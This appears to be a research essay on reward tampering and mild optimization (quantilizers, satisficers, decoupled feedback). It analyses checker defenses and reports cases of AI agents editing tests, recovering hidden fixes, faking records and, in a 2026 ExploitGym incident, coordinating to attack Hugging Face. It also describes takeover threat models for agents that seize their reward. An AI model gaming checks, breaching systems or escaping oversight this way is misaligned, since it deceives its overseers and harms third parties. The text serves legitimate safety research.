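The same reasoning applies to any kind of harm, as long as harm is never negative. A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as a plan drawn from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this type. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* explains that you can't do better than quantilizing if you know only that ordinary behavior keeps the hidden harm within bounds on average.

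Carey shows that quantilizing has the best guarantee when the measure may greatly overrate a plan but can't greatly underrate one. Tampering fits this condition because it makes the verdict too favorable.

Carey also compared quantilizers with reward maximizers and with plain imitators of human play in three simple games. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to travel without falling but was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at the real aim in all three games. They clearly beat imitation in the robot game, with q at 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The agents exploited badly chosen rewards but didn't tamper with anything, so the experiment tests the general idea more than its use against tampering.

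### What a strict threshold does to the odds

An agent that picks among passing plans in proportion to their base probabilities is a quantilizer whose q is the share of ordinary plans that pass. The threshold therefore sets q. Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's ordinary plans for the sales report tamper with the timing script, and that tampering always works. Honest passes make up 20% of plans under a lenient threshold and 0.2% under a strict one. Leaving aside weak-check exploits, the odds are:

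| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 20% of plans | 0.2% of plans |
| Tampering | 0.1% of plans | 0.1% of plans |
| All passes (q) | 20.1% of plans | 0.3% of plans |
| Tampering's share of passes | about 0.5% | about 33% |

The stricter threshold removes 99% of the honest plans that passed but none of the tampering plans. Every tampering plan passes, so tampering's share equals p/q exactly in both columns. In general, p/q is only an upper bound on that share.

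*Another view of quantilizers* describes a quantilizer as treating its utility function as an estimate that tends to be accurate on average across the base distribution. In this example, the verdict is correct for 99.9% of ordinary plans but wrong for a third of the plans that pass the strict threshold.

A designer could fix q at 10% instead of letting the threshold set it. Under the strict threshold, the top 10% of plans consists of the 0.3% that pass and 9.7% that fail. The quantilizer tampers 1% of the time, passes honestly 2% of the time, and fails 97% of the time. This is safer, but the company rarely gets a faster report. If the company reruns the agent until something passes, a third of the passing results will again come from tampering. Taylor's bound applies to a single attempt, not to results selected because they passed.

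*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, argues that quantilizers and satisficers are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict the agent's planning on every task. The 97% failure rate is an extreme example of the harm this restriction can do. The report attributes the appeal of such designs to an intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization to find than the desired behavior. When the agent can edit the timing script and the limit is strict, reward hacking may take less.

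### A guarantee for corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues prove a related result in their model of corrupt rewards, where the reward an agent observes in a state can differ from the true one. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random, and stays there.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. It also assumes that the number of corrupt states is limited and that good states are common, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. So at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

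The paper writes q for the number of corrupt states and |S| for the number of all states. To avoid confusion with the quantilizer's fraction, let c = q/|S| be the share of states that are corrupt. The proof then runs as follows:

1. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have a reward of δ or more, so the list contains at least that fraction.
2. In the worst case, every corrupt state is on the list and has a true reward of 0. Corrupt states then make up at most c/(1 − δ) of the list.
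3. Every other state on the list has a true reward of at least δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least δ(1 − c/(1 − δ)).
4. This expression is largest when δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so the average regret, meaning the true reward lost per step compared with the best possible choice, is at most

1 − (1 − √c)² = 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best δ | Regret at most |
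|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When corruption is rare, this is a large improvement on the agents that choose the single best-looking state, which can lose nearly everything under the same assumptions. The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads. The best threshold also falls, from 0.97 to 0.50, because a high threshold shortens the list and corrupt states then make up a larger share of it.

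The formula doesn't carry over to a pass-fail reward, because if every true reward is 0 or 1, the assumption about good states would require every state to be a real success. But the reasoning in the second and third steps still works without that assumption. Every uncorrupted state on the list now has a true reward of 1, so the average regret is at most the corrupt share of the passing states. This is the same calculation as in the sales report, with states in place of plans.

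Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilizing agents on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, whether there was one good tile or four. The quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38 with one good tile, depending on δ, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four. Results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent picks a tile at random and stays on it.

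### What counts as one plan

The agent in the theorem chooses among states, but Everitt and colleagues warn that choosing among high-scoring policies (complete rules for how to act) usually won't give the same protection. If many routes lead to one corrupt state, most high-scoring policies may be different ways of reaching it.

They give an example with two states. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that picks among actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. An agent that picks at random between the two states ends up there half the time.

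The timing script has the same problem. An agent could replace the measured time with 1 second, 1.1 seconds, or any other number below 2, or it could delete or reverse the comparison. If each version counts as a separate plan, tampering makes up a large share of the passing plans because there are so many ways to do it. Taylor's design weights plans by their probability in the base distribution instead of counting them equally, so it depends on choosing that distribution well.

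Everitt and colleagues' own solution is to pick among policies that get their reward from different sets of states. They say this version is impractical because of the data, memory and computation it would need.

Coding agents raise a further difficulty because they act in many small steps. Suppose one way of tampering takes three steps, each with a 10% chance in the base distribution once the agent has taken the step before. The whole plan has a probability of 0.1%, so a 0.1-quantilizer that picks among whole plans chooses it at most 1% of the time. A quantilizer that works one step at a time could take all three steps with certainty, because each is common enough to fill the top 10% on its own. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.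 The algorithm works only for environments with a finite number of states, and a folder of editable files has far too many possible states to list.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model provides a convenient base distribution. It generates text by sampling, so each attempt at a task is a random draw from the plans it ordinarily produces. Developers can run it many times and keep one of the results that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this procedure. If a is the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all, then choosing at random among the passes from N independent attempts yields a correct result with probability

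(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of passes that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. With the strict threshold from the sales report, a/s is 0.2/0.3, so the company's chance of getting a correct result can't exceed two in three.

Random choice still has an advantage over keeping the best score. Suppose the company runs 1,000 attempts, and an edited script always reports a shorter time than any honest program achieves. If the company keeps the fastest result, it gets a tampered one whenever at least one attempt involves tampering, which happens 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). If it picks at random among the results that meet the threshold, it gets a tampered one about 0.5% of the time with the lenient threshold and 32% of the time with the strict one.

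This assumes that each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the folder. If the attempts share one script, one edit to it can make every later attempt pass. Attempts within a run aren't independent either, because an agent that has failed honestly several times may be more likely to try cheating.

The odds also differ between tasks. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from a mathematics collection 27% of the time but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A threshold that is lenient on average can therefore be very strict for a third of the tasks, and almost any pass on those tasks would be false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern across models. Code that passed the standard tests was more likely to fail more thorough ones if a weaker model had written it. Those false passes came from mistakes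 the standard tests missed rather than from tampering, but the same arithmetic applies.

Recent research has focused more on best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, than on quantilizers. An event with probability p in one sample occurs somewhere in N samples with probability at most Np, so best-of-N has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the original model. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking when the score reflects true quality only on typical samples, and proposes lowering the scores of atypical responses. This could work against tampering as long as tampering is atypical.

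### When tampering is already ordinary

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. One candidate might be a model trained only to predict human text, since people asked to speed up a report rarely edit the timer. Developers then train the model further on tasks with pass-fail verdicts, which may change its behavior considerably. If that training raises tampering from 0.1% to 10% of ordinary plans and leaves honest passes unchanged, tampering's share of passes rises to 33% under the lenient threshold and 98% under the strict one. The bound p/q still holds, but with p at 10%, it allows a 0.1-quantilizer to tamper every time.

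Selection alone can cause such a change. Suppose developers train a model to imitate its own passing plans from the strict version of the sales task. A third of those plans involve tampering, so a model that imitates them perfectly will tamper in a third of its ordinary plans, up from 0.1% before the training.

Developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from an earlier version. The penalty keeps the model close to a trustworthy starting point only if that starting point stays fixed. If the distance is measured at each stage from the model produced by the previous stage, many small changes can add up to a large one.

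Commenters on *When to use quantilization* discuss the same issue using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. One suggested that with a pass-fail cutoff, good teachers would have no reason to teach to the test, since they expect to pass anyway, though weak teachers would still do it. A reply pointed out that this relies on teachers caring about real learning. Otherwise they may all exploit the test as far as they can, and picking at random among those who pass gives no protection.

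Developers could use the model from before this training as the base distribution, but it will probably also be worse at honest work. If only 0.01% of its plans pass by tampering and another 0.01% honestly meet a strict threshold, half of the passing plans involve tampering. Even when tampering is rare, a random choice among the passing plans reliably avoids it only if honest passes are much more common.

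## How much effort the threshold still limits

Someone who sets a pass-fail threshold may hope to limit both the agent's effort, meaning the time, computing power and other resources it uses, and its straying, meaning how far the result is from the intended outcome. An agent that edits one line of the timing script and stops has made almost no effort but has strayed completely, because the sales report is as slow as before.

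| What the agent does | Effort | Is the report faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the price list only once | Small | Yes |
| Rewrites everything in a faster language | Large | Yes |
| Edits the timing script and stops | Very small | No |
| Edits the script, then takes over the backup system so that nobody can restore the original | Large | No |

A threshold that fails to prevent straying might still keep effort small, which would be valuable. An agent that edits the script and stops leaves the company with a slow report and a false record, whereas one that keeps going could damage systems unrelated to the report.

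*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ranks cheating by a related measure, how far an agent's commands go beyond what an engineer could legitimately access. Reading later versions of a project that are already in the agent's own copy ranks low. Recovering hidden material ranks high, and scanning outside the project, for example by probing a blocked network connection, ranks as critical. All of these can lead to the same pass, so a pass doesn't show how far the agent went to get it.

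### Removing the last doubt

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It has no use for extra paperclips, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it maximizes its chance of success, it will keep checking, and may build better and better equipment for counting. The target limits how many paperclips the AI makes, but not how much effort it puts into checking them.

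An agent that has edited the timing script can also doubt that it will pass, because the harness might use another copy of the script or someone might look at the file. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the edit won't produce a pass, and each further precaution halves that chance. If the agent cares only about its chance of passing, every precaution helps, so it never has a reason to stop adding more.

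The gains from further precautions shrink quickly, though. If the agent treats the effort of each precaution as equivalent to losing 0.01 percentage points from its chance of passing, it stops after three, because a fourth would add only about 0.006 points. A satisficer that accepts a 99% chance of passing wouldn't take any precautions. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to an agent that maximizes its chance of passing and gives little or no weight to the effort involved. Precautions can also backfire, since a second edit might break the harness or attract attention.

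### Guarding a pass that has to last

An agent that needs only one stored verdict has little to protect afterward, but an agent that receives reward for as long as it runs has an ongoing reward to protect. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards people send. It might conclude that the goal is some state of the world that people reward, or that the goal is the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second idea, because the reward arrives either way. An agent that acts on that idea has an incentive to take control of how its reward is produced.

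Keeping that control may take far more effort than getting it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world, neutralizes everyone who could threaten it, and can then give itself the maximum reward from then on. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

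The same pressure can arise on a much smaller scale if a pass has to last. Suppose that each day there is a probability h that someone discovers the edited script and cancels the pass. The pass then survives T days with probability

(1 − h)^T

At h = 1%, the pass has a 74% chance of lasting a month but only about a 3% chance of lasting a year. An agent that wants a 95% chance of keeping its pass has to reduce h to about 0.17% for a month and 0.014% for a year. The 2-second limit is the same in both cases, but the agent that needs its pass for a year has to do much more to protect it.

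Cohen and colleagues' argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, is willing to test them, and has no strong initial bias toward the intended meaning of its reward. The last assumption looks doubtful for language models, which learn a great deal from human text about what people want and receive their tasks in words. But a model can understand what people want without acting on it, so the bias may not be enough.

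Another reply is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that wants reward, a question that comes up in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A model that earned rewards by editing scripts may have only acquired a habit of editing scripts, which gives it no reason to guard the result. This reply persuades me not to assume the worst, but it doesn't rule out that some training produces agents that pursue the checker's verdict.

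Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies, though they have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, which means making the agent care only about reward in the near future. A single verdict at the end of a run has some of the same benefit, as long as the agent doesn't care whether anyone cancels the verdict later.

### Satisficers and power

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem shows that satisficers tend to prefer choices that lead to more possible outcomes, but it does not prove that they will seek power.

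In a small version of their example, an agent can go left to outcome A, or go right and end up with either B or C. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

| Outcome worth 0 | Utility functions | Chance of going left | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
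| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B or C | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The satisficer never favors the left, and for two of the six functions it always goes right. Lowering the threshold to 0 doesn't remove this tendency to go right, because all three outcomes are then acceptable and the agent goes right two thirds of the time under every function.

More generally, suppose one set of options contains n copies of another, meaning that swapping outcomes turns the smaller set into different parts of the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many reorderings of the utility function favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Similar results hold for maximizers and for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. So if an agent has many more possible outcomes by staying in operation than by shutting down, most reorderings will favor staying in operation, or at least not favor shutting down.

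The theorem doesn't show that any particular agent has one of the goals in that majority. Training doesn't pick a goal by shuffling the values of outcomes, and "the script prints pass" is a very specific goal. The theorem also covers agents whose choices depend only on the expected utility of their options, and it assumes that the satisficer chooses evenly among all acceptable options. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that picks the passing plan requiring the least effort. If that plan is to edit one line and shut down, the agent will do that, even though shutting down closes off every other outcome.

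### When the checker is harder to alter

Leaving penalties aside, an agent that takes the easiest pass spends the smaller of H, the cost of an honest pass, and M, the cost of tampering, which includes getting past any defenses:

min(H, M)

Suppose the honest fix takes 8 hours and editing the script takes 15 minutes. If the company protects the script so that editing it takes 5 hours, the agent still edits it, working 20 times as long, and the report is still slow. If editing it takes 20 hours, the honest fix is faster, so the agent makes the fix the company wanted. A defense that is too weak can therefore increase the agent's effort without bringing it back to the task.

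But when no honest pass exists, H is infinite, so the agent spends M, no matter how large it is, unless it runs out of resources or accepts failure. Until one of those things happens, stronger defenses make the agent spend more effort, and the threshold doesn't limit that effort.

The clearest evidence from training involves agents finding leaked answers rather than tampering with the checker. In a technical report on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen (2026) describes training agents on real software bugs whose fixes were already public. The reward depended on completing the task. The team removed the links and the stored changes that could reveal the fixes, but later in training the agents found new ways to get the fixes, such as reconnecting their copy of the project to the online original. Cutting off the internet entirely wasn't practical because agents also needed it for documentation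 and software packages.

The team then added a rule that blocked commands combining a link to a code repository with a tool for network access, and told the agent why its command had failed. Rogero cites the Qwen case as an example of agents escalating when one way of cheating is blocked, which fits what happened after the first clean-up. But after improving the command blocker, the team inspected the agents' runs by hand and found that the change had effectively eliminated the behavior.

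With the blocker in place, the average run still grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. Qwen interprets this as the model getting better at long coding tasks, so the extra effort seems to have gone mostly into honest work. This is what min(H, M) predicts when a defense makes the shortcut take more effort than the task.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports another case where blocking worked. During training, the environment intercepted attempts to download known fixes and returned a warning. When the researchers lifted the restriction, the model's performance fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never practiced this kind of cheating, so its attempts to cheat succeeded less often than ordinary problem-solving. A defense during training may thus keep M high even after the defense is removed.

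### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a test system. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

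The agents in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) had a pass-fail goal on each task. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret string, called a flag, that it shouldn't have been able to get without a successful attack, and an AI judge had to agree that it used the intended flaw. The score counts solved tasks across the whole collection, and Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved 157 of 898. An agent couldn't raise its result by solving one task especially well.

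Many agents probably had no honest way to pass. METR reports that the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the collection, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag without carrying out the attack. Submitting the flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI hadn't set up the AI judge. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to examine the records of their work. They spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to make a false success look genuine. Some tampered with their own records, though METR found only small tests of this.

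METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about the scoring, not for answers. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the evaluator, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. METR's account seems more convincing to me because many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution.

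The incident shows that an agent's effort depends on the checker it thinks it faces. The real checker would have accepted the flag within hours, but the agents imagined one that was much harder to fool. This resembles Bostrom's argument, except that the agents' doubt was large and fairly reasonable. Even a satisficer would have continued if it thought the flag alone was unlikely to pass.

Doubt didn't always lead to more tampering. One agent considered interfering with the scoring process shortly before submitting its work, but dropped the idea. It was already more than 90% confident in its evidence for the flag, and it estimated that the extra tampering would help in less than 5% of cases but might carry a risk of more than 20%. An agent maximizing only its chance of passing would have made the same choice.

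The pass-fail goal doesn't explain everything that happened. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The longer agents could reason about a task, the more likely they were to take part in the message board. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which an agent trying only to pass its own task would not do. Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90% of those already established on the board joined in anyway.

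The evidence also has gaps. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it acknowledges that these agents made mistakes. Many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so we don't know how much longer they would have continued.

### Why many agents stop sooner

Most reward hacking is brief. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that looked up the fix for a Django bug in the project's history, changed the function to match and checked the result. On another task, the model copied the missing code from a folder of previously built files. Both hacks relied on leaked solutions, but tampering with the checker can be just as brief. When Hu and colleagues trained models that had learned about tampering from synthetic documents, each tended to settle on one simple method. Gemma-3-12B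 and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test run early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed how pytest reported results.

A threshold can still limit an agent's effort after it has stopped keeping the agent on the intended task. Once a short piece of code produces a pass, an agent that expects that pass to stand has no need for a more elaborate method. But these environments contained easy exploits, so the examples can't show what the same models would do without them.

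The surrounding instructions also matter. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its commercial version of Codex on ExploitGym tasks. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under simpler instructions. The pass-fail goal was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that designers could reduce an agent's effort by including a penalty for thinking in its goal. This is possible because an embedded agent's thinking is part of its world. Searching for a better plan would then subtract from what the agent is trying to gain.

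The post illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets bearing random numbers between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but may cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is x, another one improves it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. With a ticket price of c, the player should therefore stop once

x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

At a price of 0.02, the player should accept any ticket worth at least 0.8. At a price of 0.125, it should accept any ticket worth at least 0.5. The player maximizes expected profit in both cases, but the cost of searching makes it behave like a satisficer.

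The agent may also be able to tamper with the penalty, for instance by moving its computation somewhere the penalty doesn't count. The post suggests that the penalty could partly protect itself, because an agent penalized for every moment of thought may take an ordinary plan before it finds a way to escape the penalty. But if the chance of escaping is the same at every step, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually and go back to maximizing. The post describes its arguments as rough and suggests that a simple version probably wouldn't produce stable mild behavior.

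Even a penalty the agent couldn't escape would mainly limit effort. According to the post, a general penalty on computation favors plans that are simple and quick to carry out. In the timing example, this makes editing the script more attractive.

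## Putting the checker out of the agent's reach

The most direct defense against tampering is to make premise 2 false, so that nothing the agent does can alter the checker. If the agent can't make the one-line edit to the timing script, it doesn't matter how attractive the edit is. The company could lock the script, restore a clean copy before the final run, time the program on another machine, or tell the agent to leave the script alone.

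### Telling the agent not to touch the tests

An instruction not to tamper doesn't change what the agent is able to do, so premise 2 stays true. The company is then relying on the agent to rule out tampering, which premise 1 covers.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on impossible programming puzzles. All four told the agent not to modify the tests, but with the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The instruction forbade editing the tests but not writing special cases to pass them.

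In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that adding a single sentence can greatly reduce cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 60 impossible tasks in an environment where it could edit the tests, and it cheated on 22. A notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript reduced this to 8. Promising a human review, or just stating "This session is recorded," reduced it to 6, and an instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced it to 1. Honest passes on the solvable versions of the tasks didn't change.

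However, none of these cheats altered the checker. Sonnet could have edited the tests, but it always wrote a special case instead. The experiment therefore shows that wording can discourage a model from exploiting a weak check, but it provides little evidence about tampering with the checker.

### Locking and restoring files

File permissions are stronger than instructions because the operating system enforces them. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and undid any changes to them before scoring. Agents could still read the tests and did about as well on solvable tasks as before. The protection worked best on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It didn't stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or using objects that compare as equal to anything.

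Locking the scoring code also ended the tampering attempts that Atinafu and Cohen had seen in about half of ordinary runs, though the typical run took 25 to 31% longer.

A lock protects only the files that someone thought to lock, which may not include the clock helper that the timing script depends on. Restoring files before scoring has the same weakness.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that SWE-bench, for example, adds the agent's changes to a container, a closed-off software environment, and runs its tests there. Before the tests run, it restores only the test files on a list, so other files the agent has created remain. The harness then accepts the results that come out of the container. An agent can therefore leave the original tests alone and add the kind of pytest configuration file described earlier, which reports failures as passes.

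To look for such flaws in other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark's scoring. The agent works out how the benchmark produces its scores, searches for eight common types of flaw, and writes an exploit. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and rely only on what a model could see and do during a normal run. BenchJack achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. The exploits most often worked because the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, or because the evaluator relied on output the agent could influence.

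These results don't show how often ordinary agents cheat on the benchmarks. BenchJack studies the scoring code in advance and sets out to defeat it, whereas most agents are at least trying to do the task.

A second coding agent patched the benchmarks' flaws, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining flaws as "design choices to be undone", because a patch can't easily separate an agent and an evaluator that share a process.

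The four benchmarks that held up better had stronger isolation and more predictable scoring from the start. Up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means BenchJack found no further exploit, so a better attacker might still find one.

*BenchShield* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring such boundaries, argues that the boundary has to cover the whole path from what the agent can observe or modify to the final score. Locking the test files protects only part of that path.

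### Hiding the tests

An agent can't easily edit a test it can't find, or write special cases for inputs it doesn't know. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on their impossible SWE-bench tasks fell to almost zero. Performance on the solvable versions also fell, probably because agents use tests to find their own mistakes.

But the agent may still be able to reach tests that the harness doesn't show it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a connection bug in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The agent's container held a readable copy of the project that included the hidden tests and the official fix. The agent found them, ran the tests, and checked that its changed files matched the official ones byte for byte. Moving the tests to an environment the agent couldn't read would have prevented this.

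Even that may not be enough if the agent can submit code and see the results. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If a checker runs submitted code and reports on the result, the code may be able to use that report to send information back to the agent. These were leaks rather than tampering, but knowing how the checker works can make tampering easier.

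The cheating made it hard for METR to say how capable the model was. METR measures capability by a "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
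| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats.

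### Recomputing the result elsewhere

A stronger defense is to keep the agent's work and discard the environment where it did the work. The company would stop the agent, copy the sales program to a clean machine, and time it there with its own script. Any edits to the original script would then make no difference.

Ghosh's system works much like this. The agent runs in a container without network access. After the container stops, the host machine copies the agent's files and runs hidden tests on them in new containers. A program outside the agent's container also keeps a cryptographically signed log of the agent's tool calls, so later changes to the log can be detected. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's transcript hid two tool calls from a simple program standing in for a judge, but the signed log still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs.

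Putting the checker on a separate machine doesn't help much if the agent's code can interfere with it there. Wang and colleagues list this as a distinct type of flaw, in which an agent sends a remote test server code that attacks the evaluator when run. The company should therefore run the sales program in one process and time it from another. The timer should accept only data from the program, as Hu and colleagues' stricter evaluator did when it converted each result to text.

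An isolated checker can also be weak. Ghosh tested fixed rules for detecting cheating from the signed log and other records kept by the host. The rules caught only 27 of 55 cheats, because many special cases look like ordinary code. A language model judge caught all 55, even when it read only the agent's final report. The agents had admitted the special case in every report, but only because the harness prompted them for one. Ghosh concludes that a secure record gives a judge reliable evidence but can't replace the judge.

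Some checkers can't be moved to another machine. If a human supervisor grades an assistant while talking to it, the assistant can influence the grade through the conversation. One option is to ask for the grade at a time or place where the assistant's current action can't affect it.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues studied this idea in their 2017 model of corrupt rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a state is only while it is in that state, so the household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower never gets a reading that contradicts the false one. But if the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower, the broken sensor is no longer its only source of information about the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback.

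Suppose that at most q states are corrupt. A corrupt state may give false information about any state, while the others give correct information or none. For each state s′, let N(s′) be the number of states from which the agent can learn its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every s′, it can observe the reward from a state known to be safe, or

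N(s′) > 2q

They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

In the proof, the agent trusts what it learns from a safe observing state if there is one, and otherwise takes a majority vote. With q = 2 and five observing states, at most two reports are false, so at least three agree on the true reward. With only four observing states, the vote could be tied. In ordinary reinforcement learning, N(s′) is 1 because each state reports only on itself. Unless the state is known to be safe, the condition then holds only if q is 0, so that nothing is corrupt.

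Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can choose actions whose average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

For the sales report, a clean machine can serve as the safe state. The company could instead use five graders and take a majority vote, which would be reliable if the agent could corrupt at most two. But if all five graders read the same log, one edit to the log could corrupt them all. The theorem treats q as a fixed limit, but in practice q depends on what the agent can do.

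### REALab and decoupled approval

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built *REALab*, a simulated world in which they could observe agents tampering with their reward. An agent moves around a three-dimensional room collecting apples. The simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in the same room, rather than sending it through a protected channel, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other also falsifies every reading after that. The researchers measure tampering by comparing the value the simulator wrote with the value the agent reads.

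*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy in this world. A supervisor scores each action by how good it expects the long-term consequences to be, so the agent needs to consider only the immediate score. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

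An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score that arrives. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action the agent asks about | Average score if it also takes that action | Average score if it draws the two actions separately |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 5 |

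If the agent always asks about the action it takes, tampering appears better by 9. If it draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, it tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 5 and honest work stays ahead by 1, the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs, on average, in each update to the policy, provided that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question.

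In their main task, an agent had to collect small apples and then open a door to a large one. The results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

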